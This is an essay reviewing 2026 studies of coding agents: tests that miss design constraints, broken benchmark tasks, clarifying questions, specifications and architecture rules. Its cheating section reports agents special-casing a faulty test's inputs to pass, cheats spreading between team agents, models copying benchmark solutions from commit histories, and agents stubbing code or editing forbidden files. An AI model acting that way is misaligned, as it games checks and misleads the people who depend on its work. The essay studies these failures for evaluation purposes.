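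Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the new version and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These tasks are larger and harder than METR's, so we can't tell from the scores whether the gap has narrowed since 2025. The scores do show that strong recent models still miss a lot of what maintainers want. Some of the criteria cover unstated requirements that a careful developer would infer. For example, if the prompt reports a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places.

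A merge decision is an imperfect measure too. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and audits often found edge cases the original developers missed.

### Rules that appear only in code reviews

METR's maintainers each applied their own judgement. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to write such judgements down so that they could check every agent against the same list. Their benchmark, SWE-Shield, has 495 issues from six projects and 1,787 design constraints.

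The constraints come from old code reviews. A language model extracted reviewers' suggestions from the discussions and checked the code's history to see whether developers had adopted them. It then merged similar suggestions into constraints, each with a problem, one or more acceptable solutions, and the conditions under which each solution applies. For instance, a project's developers may want certain functions to pass errors to their callers instead of handling the errors themselves. Two annotators checked whether the constraints were relevant to the issues they had been matched with, and rejected about a quarter of the matches.

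Yu and colleagues count an agent's fix as satisfying the design only if it follows every constraint that applies. On the easier part of the benchmark, agents passed the tests on 70% to 77% of the issues. Across both parts, 33% to 50% of their fixes satisfied the design.

Some fixes didn't satisfy the design only because none of the constraints applied to them. Live-SWE-agent, running Gemini 3 Pro, passed the tests on 77% of the easier issues. It satisfied the design on 43% of them and violated at least one constraint on 36%, and no constraint applied to its fix on the remaining 21%. Still, every agent in the study violated at least one constraint on more than a third of the issues.

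One example comes from Django, a popular framework for building websites in Python, where some database queries were returning duplicate rows. A developer added `distinct()`, which removes duplicates. The tests passed and the project accepted the fix, but other developers later removed it because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL, one of Django's supported databases. The issue stayed open for almost ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`, which checks only whether a matching row exists. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to Live-SWE-agent, the agent also used `distinct()` and passed every test in the benchmark.

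Yu and colleagues treat this as a design failure, but it could equally count as a gap in the tests, since a test that ran the right query on PostgreSQL might have caught it. The same is true of another Django issue, about file locking. Reviewers wanted the code to catch only the error that appears when another process already holds the lock. The agent's fix caught every operating-system error, so it could treat a failing disk as a locked file. Someone could write a test for that too, once they had thought of it. In both cases, the necessary knowledge was in a review discussion that neither the issue nor the tests mentioned.

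Passing the tests was barely associated with satisfying the design. Yu and colleagues measured the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). The highest value for any agent was 0.12, and none was statistically significant. On the harder issues, 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's fixes that passed the tests satisfied the design, compared with 48% of those that failed.

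These numbers depend on a judge that makes mistakes. Three language models voted on whether each fix followed each constraint, and when two experts checked a sample, they agreed with the verdicts 80.8% of the time. If each verdict were a simple yes or no and 19% were wrong at random, a correlation would shrink to about 62% of its true size (1 − 2 × 0.19). A measured correlation of 0.12 would then mean a true one of about 0.19, which is still weak. Systematic errors could distort the results more. For example, many constraints come from the review of the human fix for the same issue, so the judge might mark down a different but equally good solution. The conditions attached to each constraint should prevent some of this.

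When Yu and colleagues showed agents the relevant constraints and had them revise their first attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell only from 37% to 31%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 40% to 35%. Most of the agents also passed slightly fewer tests afterwards. In one case, the agent recognised that it should reuse an existing function but treated that as one option among several, so its code sometimes fell back on a new version of the same logic. This suggests that not knowing the constraints was only part of the problem. However, the study tested 2025 models and gave them only one round of revision.

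### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be wrong in the other direction. SWE-Shield's harder issues come from SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a successor to SWE-bench Verified. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27% of all public tasks). Separately, five software engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken (34%). Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so neither would have caught a flaw that the filter missed.

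In many broken tasks, the tests enforce details that the prompt never mentions. Suppose the online shop's owner asks for customer accounts, and the agent writes a working feature with a central class called `CustomerAccount`. If the hidden tests look for `UserAccount`, they all fail. Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports that some tasks do check for exact class names, and that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. Other prompts leave out whole requirements that the tests enforce, or point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

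OpenAI attributes the tests' strictness to their origin in pull requests. A developer who writes tests for a pull request wants to check that particular change and has no reason to allow for every other solution. The people involved had also often discussed the change at length, while the agent sees only a short description. A company that reuses its existing tests to judge an agent's new feature could easily have the same problem. Bun's tests avoided it because they checked what the program did.

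Some broken tasks have the opposite fault: their tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI's agents flagged this as the problem in 4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers flagged it in 9%.

The best pass rate seems too high to have come from sound tasks alone. It had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months, and 80% is about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 to 249 tasks were broken, only 482 to 531 were sound, so even a model that solved every sound task must also have passed at least 56 broken ones. Thin tests can explain some of these passes. In the others, the model must have met requirements that nobody had stated, whether by guessing well, following the project's conventions or remembering the published solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already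 dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

These flaws also affect the two earlier studies. Yu and colleagues used SWE-Bench Pro's tests for their harder issues, and tests that fail good fixes would weaken any link between passing and good design. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that the grader rejected. It checked a small number of these rejected fixes and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. But OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found that 35.5% of the 138 had tests that enforced specific implementation details. An older OpenAI model had repeatedly struggled with all 138, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. Even so, METR's gap may be slightly too large.

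### Gaps, mistakes and cheating

Tests can therefore have gaps, like the one that allowed the `distinct()` fix to pass, or mistakes, like requiring an unstated class name, without the agent acting dishonestly. Cheating is a separate problem, in which the agent passes the check in a way its instructions forbid.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used programming problems that make it fairly easy to tell cheating from an honest error. Each problem came with one faulty test. Imagine a test that expects an addition function to return 5 for 2 + 2. Every correct function fails that test. The instructions banned special treatment of the tests' inputs and required agents that couldn't complete the task to stop and explain why. An agent could pass the faulty test only by breaking the ban, for example by adding a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs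 are 2.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that wasn't given that sentence. Directing an agent by a measurable goal such as "you're done when the tests pass" gives it much the same message.

Cheating also spread between agents. In another experiment, agents worked in teams and could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better than rejection, at least if the cheat hadn't already been marked as accepted.

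Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when Vaid showed it a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Claude models may not do better than GPT models in other settings, since Vaid cites other researchers who found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and put a faulty test in nearly every problem. The results are therefore evidence of what can push agents towards cheating, but the percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work.

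The Angular libraries fall in between. Ma and colleagues say that those agents weren't cheating, because the tests were fair and a proper library would have passed them. But the task file had ruled out a big demo, and one GPT run announced early on that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate. The agents' confident closing messages could also mean that they hadn't noticed what was missing, and Ma and colleagues don't settle which it was. Sumner's agents, which replaced difficult functions with stubs so that Bun's code would compile, are a similar case.

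The right remedy depends on which of these problems a team has. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would catch a function that returns 5 for one particular pair of inputs. Hidden tests wouldn't have helped with the Angular libraries, because the agents there already couldn't read the test code. Those runs needed a test that went through the library, or a person who opened the project and checked that the library was there. Somebody has to correct a faulty test, whether or not it is hidden. The team may first learn of the fault from an agent that stops and reports it, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, so the instructions should give agents a way to do that.

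## How much does a fuller statement of requirements help?

If the tests leave out part of what people want, an obvious remedy is to write more of it down before the agent starts. Ordinary projects can't show how much this helps, because hardly anyone builds the same program twice, once from a short request and once from a long one. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *ICAE-Bench*. They took finished programs, had a language model describe what each one does, and hid parts of the description from the agent.

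### One program described at several lengths

ICAE-Bench has 480 tasks, each based on an open-source program. A language model turned the program's own tests into cases that supply an input and compare the output with the original program's, and added some harder cases. It also wrote a full requirements document, which explains each feature and gives one or two examples of inputs and outputs. These documents average 6,764 tokens, or perhaps 5,000 words. The agent has to build the program from scratch and can use any structure.

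At the vaguest level, the agent gets a request of about 276 tokens, written in the style of a non-technical manager. It might ask for a program that reads a certain kind of file, without listing every format or saying what to do with damaged files. On average, the request leaves slightly more than 20 points open. The second level restores some of them. The third keeps most of the full document but leaves out a few hard-to-guess details, such as an arbitrary constant.

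The agent can ask a simulated user, played by another language model, up to 16 questions. The answers come only from a stored list of the hidden details. The simulated user reveals only details the agent asks about, at most three per reply, and gives a stock reply if a question matches nothing on the list.

With the vaguest requests, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most cases, at 38.2%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 37.2%. No model passed every case on more than 13 of the 480 programs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the differences between levels of detail are more informative than these scores.

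Peng and colleagues compared the levels on 50 of the smaller programs. Four of the six models did best with the full document, although their results didn't always improve from one level to the next. The researchers also attached every stored answer to the vague request, so that the agent had nothing left to ask. The same four models still did worse than with the full document. GPT-5.5 had judged the two versions equivalent beforehand for all 50 programs, so the document's advantage probably didn't come from extra facts. It may have come from explaining one feature at a time, whereas the stored answers were a list of separate points.

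### Getting the information and using it

Peng and colleagues distinguish two problems. A vague request leaves out requirements that the agent could learn by asking, and an agent that knows the requirements still has to turn them into a coherent program that meets them.

An agent can uncover more of the hidden details without passing more cases. GPT-5.5's questions drew out 73.7% of them and Claude Opus 4.8's drew out 69.6%, yet GPT-5.5 passed slightly fewer cases. The researchers also varied the number of questions GLM-5.1 asked on the 50 smaller programs. It passed 22.9% of cases with 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. The drop between 16 and 24 is small enough to be chance, but the extra questions clearly didn't help much, even though they uncovered more details. When the researchers used a simulated user that revealed more of the hidden details (75% instead of 64%), GLM-5.1's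 pass rate fell to 27.4%.

Putting the same information in a form that the agent could run helped far more. By default, GLM-5.1 could get example inputs and outputs only by asking for them. In one experiment, the researchers placed those examples in its workspace as ready-made test files, and its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, although it learned slightly fewer of the hidden details than before. The gain extended to cases that weren't in the files, so the agent hadn't simply memorised the examples. With the files, it could run its program after each change and see which outputs were wrong.

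In the same experiment, the design score fell from 43.2 to 38.5 out of 100. The drop is weak evidence that agents neglect structure when they have tests to pass, although it is consistent with the earlier evidence. A language model scored the code, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with the average rating of three human reviewers. Letting GLM-5.1 choose how long to think, without any test files, lowered the design score by a similar amount, from 43.2 to 37.9.

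*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from asking questions. Its 100 tasks were based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Before coding, agents could ask unlimited questions of a simulated client that knew the complete requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 tasks without asking anything, 49 after asking, and 75 when it received the complete requirements at the start. Asking therefore produced a net gain of 43 tasks, and supplying the details it had failed to draw out produced a further net gain of 26. It failed the remaining 25 even with the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5, 39 and 71 tasks under the same three conditions.

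Part of the first jump may come from learning how the tests would run the program, such as which commands and file formats they used. Tests in other benchmarks often depend on details that the task descriptions omit. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal, 2026) flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro for this problem. A SWE-Clar task also counts as solved only if every test passes. With the complete requirements, Luna met 93% of the individual requirements, but a task has about five, and missing any one of them fails the task.

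The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 tasks after asking the client questions, though it had helped to write the tasks and tests, which may have favoured it. Agents could ask as many questions as they wanted, but they stopped early. By the time they started coding, the client had fully revealed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. When Li and colleagues quizzed the agents on fully revealed requirements, they gave wrong answers 3% to 6% of the time and incomplete ones 2% to 15%. For these jobs, asking too little seems to have been a bigger problem than misunderstanding the replies.

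### Knowing what to ask

SWE-Clar instructed agents to ask about anything unclear. In everyday use, an agent first has to notice that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) divides clarification into three steps: detecting the gap, asking a targeted question and using the answer.

Agents seem to do better when a separate agent looks for missing information. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) removed context from the issues in SWE-bench Verified and gave the incomplete issues to agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single agent that both looked for missing information and wrote the code resolved 61.2% of the issues. Two agents that split these jobs resolved 69.4%, close to what agents achieved with the full text. The two-agent system also asked fewer questions on simple issues.

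Each question takes up somebody's time, so asking about everything isn't a solution. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that models left to decide what to ask often miss necessary questions, and that an older method, ClarifyGPT, asks many unnecessary ones. ClarifyGPT writes several versions of a program and asks about the points where they behave differently. CONTRA also looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, but filters out the unnecessary ones before asking. Looking for changes in behaviour is a sensible test for requirements, but it would miss questions about architecture. For example, whether other code may read the accounts table directly makes no difference to behaviour today, so a method like this wouldn't raise it.

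Guessing is riskier when the agent works on running systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents vague instructions for operating software, in 69 groups of tasks based on real incidents. When it was unclear which system an instruction referred to, agents tended to act on the wrong one. Signs that a mistake could do widespread damage only weakly affected what they did.

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks an agent to "add discount codes to the checkout". A good agent would first read the existing code to learn how the shop stores prices and issues refunds. It would then ask about the rules it can't learn from the code.

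| Question | Owner's answer | What the answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| Does a percentage discount also apply to delivery? | No, only to the goods | With 10% off, £50 of goods and £5 delivery cost £50.00 and not £49.50 |
| Can a customer use two codes on one order? | No, refuse the second | The checkout keeps the first discount and shows a message |
| A customer uses a code for £10 off orders of £50 or more, buys a £30 shirt and a £20 hat, then returns the hat. How much do we refund? | £16 | Refunds spread the discount over the items in proportion to their prices |
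| Who can create codes? | Only the manager | Support staff can look up a code but can't add one |

Three refund amounts are defensible. The shop could return the hat's full price of £20. It could return £16, because the hat's share of the £10 discount is £4. Or it could return £10, because the customer paid £40 and the shirt alone costs £30, which is too little to qualify for the discount. An agent that doesn't ask will pick one of these amounts, and its own tests will confirm that choice. The owner may never have thought about the question, in which case asking it prompts them to decide on a requirement that didn't exist before.

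Other questions would waste the owner's time. "How should discounts work?" is too broad to answer usefully. Whether codes should ignore capitalization is a real choice, but it is easy to change later, so the agent can assume that they should and say so in its summary. Most of the answers in the table are also detailed enough to become tests, which should help the agent more than the same rules in prose, judging by the test-file experiment.

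### When no finished version exists

Peng and colleagues could supply exact examples because the finished program already existed. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets 25 tasks that don't prescribe a reference implementation. They ask a coding agent to build, extend or tune another agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or turns documents into editable slides. For the building and extending tasks, the coding agent gets a written requirement and two example cases, which it can use to test its work. The researchers then run the finished product on six new cases, which cover parts of the requirement that the examples left out, and a language model grades the results out of 100.

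The best average was 19.1 for building an agent from nothing and 31.6 for extending an existing one. Of the recorded test runs, 58% failed a basic validity check, usually because the new agent crashed or ran out of time. In 11 of the 50 attempts to build an agent from nothing, the product scored at least 90 on the two examples by the end of development, but those products averaged only 9.9 on the new cases. The requirement had stated what the new cases would test, so the coding agents weren't short of information. In eight of ten attempts by the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to extend an existing agent, the final version still broke a requirement that feedback on the examples had identified as broken.

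Wang and colleagues also varied what the coding agent received on two of the tasks. Giving it two examples instead of none raised the average score by 34 points for PDF translation and 29 for slides. Giving it four instead of two didn't raise either score, and the slides score dropped from 33.5 to 15.2. In a separate comparison, telling the agent which components to build and how to connect them made little difference to PDF translation but lowered the slides score from 29.6 to 7.4. These scores are averages of three attempts, which varied a lot. On another task, the same model scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 under identical conditions.

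Examples helped in both benchmarks, but only the AgentSWE study reports agents overfitting to them. One likely reason is that ICAE-Bench's files had an example or two for every feature, while AgentSWE's two cases showed only a small part of what the customer wanted. A company writing examples for a new feature would probably do better to cover each rule once than to illustrate the main rule several times.

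### Specifying first or correcting a draft

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that models did better when requests came in stages, whereas the evidence so far favours telling the agent as much as possible at the start. It tested models on the same 61 tasks, presented in three ways, with the same final checks. On average, models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they got the whole specification at once, 51.6% when the requests came in stages, and 64.1% when they also received corrections along the way. GPT-6 Astra benefited less, going from 59.0% to 68.9% and then 72.1%. The corrections came to about two messages per task.

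The result suggests that an agent handles a long list of requirements better in portions, and that going back over failures helps a lot. A company still has to work out what it wants, because the complete specification existed before the researchers divided it into stages, and somebody has to notice a fault before correcting it.

SWE-Clar seems to contradict this. When its agents could keep asking questions while they coded, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate dropped from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers. The two findings may still be compatible. A request for a new feature leaves most earlier work valid, but a late answer about a feature the agent has already built can invalidate that work. Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash were also the cheapest models in the study, and stronger ones might do better.

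Real clients don't know all their requirements at the start. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came later. But the simulated users in these benchmarks can answer any relevant question immediately, so the benchmarks measure how well agents extract decisions people have already made and can't measure how often a person has to see a draft before deciding.

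In spec-driven development, people and agents write a specification, and usually a plan and a list of tasks, before any code exists. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and studied Reddit discussions and 266 public projects. Most practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from newer models. Many skipped the process for small changes and bug fixes. One team reported on Reddit that spec-driven development used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long, and that the team couldn't prove the code was any better.

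There is little controlled evidence on whether fuller requirements help. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, ran a spec-driven process 128 times and found that making agents consult the existing code at each stage raised quality by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The runs without this step also started with a specification, so the result doesn't show whether having one helps. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, followed nine features across seven of their own projects, with a person approving every document before the next stage. An AI reviewer reported faults serious enough to need fixing in 15 of the 20 documents it checked. The agents finished all the planned tasks for five of the nine features, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many they would have finished without the documents.

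Agents now write many of these specifications themselves, which takes people little effort, but it is unclear how much the specifications add. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found 27 prompts in student projects where the student asked an agent for a specification. Half were 120 words or shorter, and one was just "you can write the spec". An agent that expands five words into several pages has to fill them with guesses and whatever it finds in the project. The pages are useful if somebody reads them and corrects the guesses, but Agarwal and colleagues found that most people who used spec-driven tools read the specifications only in part or had other agents review them.

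Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from people working out what they want, more than from the agent having the document. They propose testing this by having developers write a specification and then withholding it from the agent. If the developers' results still improved, a conversation or a short plan might work as well with less effort. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) already asks for a plan first when a request is vague, to avoid paying for a lot of work in the wrong direction. Another finds code much easier to review when it started from their own specification, because they have already decided what to build and how.

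A long specification also needs upkeep. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that still lists the length of a login session as 30 minutes after the team has deliberately changed it to 60. An agent that later reads the specification may change the session length back to 30. In the student projects, only 12% of specifications changed after work on the code had started. Some of the rest may have needed no changes, but others were probably out of date.

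GPT-6 Astra cost about $5.40 per task in SWE-Clar and GPT-5.6 Luna about 10 cents, so throwing away a draft usually costs less than paying someone to spend an hour describing it in advance. The larger expense is finding out what is wrong with the draft. If a discount code also reduced the delivery charge, the shop's owner would notice the first time they tried one, and could have it fixed in minutes. A wrong refund rule might go unnoticed until customers start returning hats, and by then the shop may have paid out the wrong amount many times. It makes sense to settle rules like the refund rule before the agent starts, and to leave many of the others until there is a draft to look at.

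## Does writing the architecture down make agents follow it?

A shop owner can test the refund rules in the shop's software by returning a hat, because those rules concern what the software does. Nobody can test the architecture that way, but an agent that gets no instructions about it still has to choose one.

### What agents choose when nobody tells them

*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes five ways that a team can end up with an architecture nobody has reviewed. Different models structure code differently, so choosing a model affects the architecture. An agent that divides a job among sub-agents also divides the program into modules. Where the team has set no rules, the agent falls back on habits from its training. Project templates come with a framework, a database and a login system. The coding tool often determines how the finished program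 connects to outside services. These decisions take seconds, and the agent usually leaves no record of its reasons.

To illustrate this, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts. The chatbot that answered questions from a list of FAQs took 141 lines of code, the one that replied with structured, validated data took 472, and the one that could search a knowledge base, look up accounts and call in a person took 827. The researchers attribute the differences to the wording of the prompts, but the prompts also specified different features, and a chatbot that looks up accounts needs more code than one that doesn't. All three chatbots use the web framework Express, and the third stores data in an SQLite database, though neither appears in the prompts as summarised in the paper. A team could approve the third chatbot without noticing that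 they now have a database to maintain.

Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, tested what an agent builds from requirements alone. The program was a task manager with 25 routes (the requests it must answer, such as creating a task or assigning it to someone). An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the features, routes and data fields, but nothing about structure. In all three attempts, it built a working program that handled every route and used a simple design in which all the code shares the same data.

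Canedo wanted a different design, with separate services for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications. Each service kept its own data, and services could communicate only through an event bus, which passes messages between them. A language model scored how well the agent followed this architecture, and the average score rose from 3.0 to 7.7 out of 10 when the agent got a prose description of the design.

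The judge compared the simple design with one the agent had never seen, so the low score doesn't mean the simple design was bad. Shared data may be sensible in a small program. But the agent didn't come up with the event bus on its own in any of the three attempts, so a team that wants one has to ask for it.

### Following the rules can cost working code

Asking agents to follow structural rules may make their code less correct. *Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) measured how correctness changes as these rules accumulate. In every task of the main experiment, agents wrote the server for a small blogging site from scratch, using the same 500-line description of the requests it must answer. They had to use one of eight web frameworks and follow one of ten sets of up to three further rules, which made 80 tasks.

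The researchers then ran 291 checks on each finished server and used simple scripts to test whether the code followed the structural rules. They compared pairs of tasks that differed in only one rule to estimate how much harder each rule made the task.

| Rule | Average change in checks passed |
|---|---|
| Split the code into four layers, each in its own folder and depending only on the layer below | −9 points |
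| Store the data in PostgreSQL | −19 points |
| Store the data in SQLite | −14 points |
| Use a particular object-relational mapper, a library that converts between a program's objects and database rows | −1 to −2 points |

For the more capable combinations of model and harness, the share of checks passed was 30 percentage points lower on average with all three extra rules than with none. In the OpenHands harness, Qwen3-Coder-Next dropped from 73% to 28% and MiniMax-M2.5 from 96% to 79%. With all three rules, even MiniMax-M2.5 passed every check in only 8% of its runs.

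The agents did follow the rules, though. Dente and colleagues gave a score of zero to any run that broke one, but ignoring these penalties only reduces the average drop from 30 points to 28. Among runs that passed the tests, at most 0.7% broke a structural rule. Nearly all the loss therefore came from servers that didn't work properly. However, the scripts were lenient. They accepted three of the four layers and counted the mapper as used if the code imported it, so an agent could have imported it and still written its own queries.

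Some of these rules add work, which probably explains part of the drop. An agent that can store data however it likes could presumably keep every article in memory and avoid database queries altogether. When a language model classified the failures of Qwen3-Coder-Next in one harness, faulty queries and errors in using the database or the mapper made up 47% of the logic errors. This part of the drop reflects the difficulty of working with databases more than the difficulty of following architectural rules.

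The layering rule is a better test, because it adds no features and still lowered scores by 9 points. One likely reason is that each change has to be consistent across more files. Suppose the blog's articles need a subtitle. In a program with one main file, the agent might need two edits. With four layers, it may have to add the subtitle to the data model, the database code, the service and the request handler. If it forgets one of them, the subtitle doesn't reach the reader. The agents also had to process more text when there were more rules, with average input per run rising from about 1 million tokens with no extra rules to 3.1 million with all three.

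Requiring a particular framework can also force an agent to use one it handles less well. Agents passed about half of the checks with Express or Flask, where the developer spells out most things in code, but only about a quarter with Django and FastAPI, which rely more on conventions. Instructions may also interfere with each other unpredictably. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that demands about format, persona and urgency could be harmless separately but greatly reduce correctness when combined. That study used short Python problems, and the effect didn't appear in the GPT-4.1 models, so it is only weak evidence about architectural instructions.

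The 30-point drop probably overstates the number of faults. The checks run in a fixed order, and later ones depend on earlier ones, so one mistake in the login code can make dozens of them fail. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available. A team can't simply remove the rules that lower the score, since a shop that keeps its orders in memory loses them when the server restarts. The results still support Perry and Wolf's advice to state only the necessary constraints, and they suggest testing behaviour more thoroughly when there are many constraints.

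### Prose, diagrams or code

A rule such as "use PostgreSQL" takes one line, but a whole design needs a longer description. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an experiment by Cervantes and colleagues in which a language model's code followed the intended design more closely when the model had an architecture document. *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference such documents make by having an agent rebuild 29 existing Python libraries.

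Sas and colleagues first had language models reconstruct design documents from each library's files and a map of its internal dependencies. An agent running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next then rebuilt the library from scratch. In every run, the agent got a statement of the library's purpose, 30% of the tests, and a list of the modules, classes and functions that the tests use. In half of the runs, it also got the requirements and the architecture. The researchers graded the rebuilt libraries on the remaining tests, which they kept hidden from the agent.

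The extra documents made no clear difference to whether the code worked. The agent passed 33.7% of the hidden tests without them and 35.8% with them, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A larger effect might have been hard to see because about 70% of the runs reached the 1,000-step limit.

The structure did move closer to the original. Sas and colleagues compared the modules in the two versions, leaving out those that the agent already knew about from the list. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's modules that match one in the original, and recall (R) is the share of the original's modules that the agent recreated. They combined the two into one score:

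F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the original has ten such modules, and the agent creates eight, of which five match. P is 5/8, R is 5/10 and F1 is 0.56. If it creates nine and six match, F1 rises to 0.63. The actual averages were 0.54 without the extra documents and 0.63 with them, so adding the documents produced roughly one more matching module in ten.

That is a modest gain for a document that names many of the modules. The agent built 70% of the modules the documents named outside the list, compared with 58% of the same modules when it didn't have the documents. Errors in the documents may partly explain the small gain. A language model that reviewed a larger sample of documents from the same two generators gave them only 3.0 and 2.4 out of 5 for correctness. Code that resembles the original also isn't necessarily well designed, although a team that had chosen the original structure deliberately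 would want that resemblance.

Canedo's main experiment compared five ways of writing down the task manager's design: ordinary prose, diagrams with numbered rules and reasons, an OpenAPI description of the routes, a textual modelling language called C4, and interface contracts in TypeScript. Canedo added rules to the contracts, such as a ban on one service importing another. Canedo ran each of six models three times on every format, for 90 trials.

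The format made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6's average scores, which ranged from 8.33 to 8.50 out of 10, but prose used less than half as many tokens as diagrams with rules. The other five models' scores varied more. Each scored higher with at least one structured format than with prose, but the best format differed from model to model.

All six models covered all 25 routes only when given the TypeScript contracts, but Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 covered every route in every format. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied most, scoring 33% with prose, diagrams and OpenAPI, 67% with C4 and 100% with contracts. Canedo takes the 33% to mean that the model left out two thirds of the routes. But each format had three trials, so the model could also have scored 33% or 67% if the checking program found all of the routes in one or two trials and none in the rest. In that case, the results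 for prose and contracts differed by only two trials.

Canedo's two measures also gave conflicting results. With the contracts, Gemini 2.5 Pro got full marks from the automatic checks for routes and architecture, but its average score from the judge was 4.5, the lowest of any model with any format. Contracts still have a practical advantage because the compiler can check them. If the accounts service lacks a function that its contract requires, the agent gets an error naming the function. For a strong model, though, a team can probably write its design in plain prose and spend the effort on deciding what the design should be.

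### What to put in a context file

Many teams keep architectural instructions in a context file such as AGENTS.md, but the evidence on whether these files help is mixed. In Ghimire and Damian's review of earlier research, one study found that they reduced running time and the amount of text agents produced, while other controlled studies found higher costs and little or no increase in tasks completed.

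The content of the file seems to matter. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that agents follow explicit instructions well but gain nothing from overviews of the project. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the most helpful rules were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". These results fit together because an agent can list the folders itself, but the code rarely shows what the team has decided never to do. If the online shop stopped using a payment library because of a security problem, the agent needs to know that so that it doesn't install the library again.

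Agents don't always follow instructions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a case in which a user told an agent not to modify any existing code, but the agent changed core configuration files, which stopped the system from starting. Ghimire and Damian also cite an experiment in which agents followed their instructions less well as a session went on.

Concrete rules are probably also easier for agents to follow. Almost no working server in the Constraint Decay experiment broke the rules about folders and databases, whereas agents in SWE-Shield often broke design constraints even when they had been shown them. "Use PostgreSQL" leaves little to interpret, but a constraint about which function should handle an error requires the agent to recognise when it applies. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation is only a guess.

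Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026) link committed configuration files to smaller drops in code quality after teams adopt coding agents. This doesn't show that the files caused the difference, since a team careful enough to write good instructions may also review code carefully.

An instruction is also less useful if it doesn't match the code. Ghimire and Damian checked context files from 3,346 open-source projects and estimate that only 2.2% of about 41,000 references to files and folders were wrong. Rules about which parts of the code may import which were less reliable. Of the 184 rules they could check, at least 33 (18%) were already broken on the day each rule was written.

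In 26 of those 33 cases, all of the offending code was older than the project's first context file. The teams were often describing the architecture they wanted, sometimes in the middle of a long migration. One project's file said its business code must not use a standard Go library for handling JSON data, but that code imported the library in 107 places. A new employee would probably ask a colleague about the conflict. Ghimire and Damian leave it to future work to test whether agents follow the written rule or the existing code.

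A team can avoid this problem by writing down the exceptions and the reason for the rule. For example, it could write, "New code must use the new JSON library; the old one remains in the billing folder until we replace it." But Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of popular projects which found that 74% of the instructions gave no reason.

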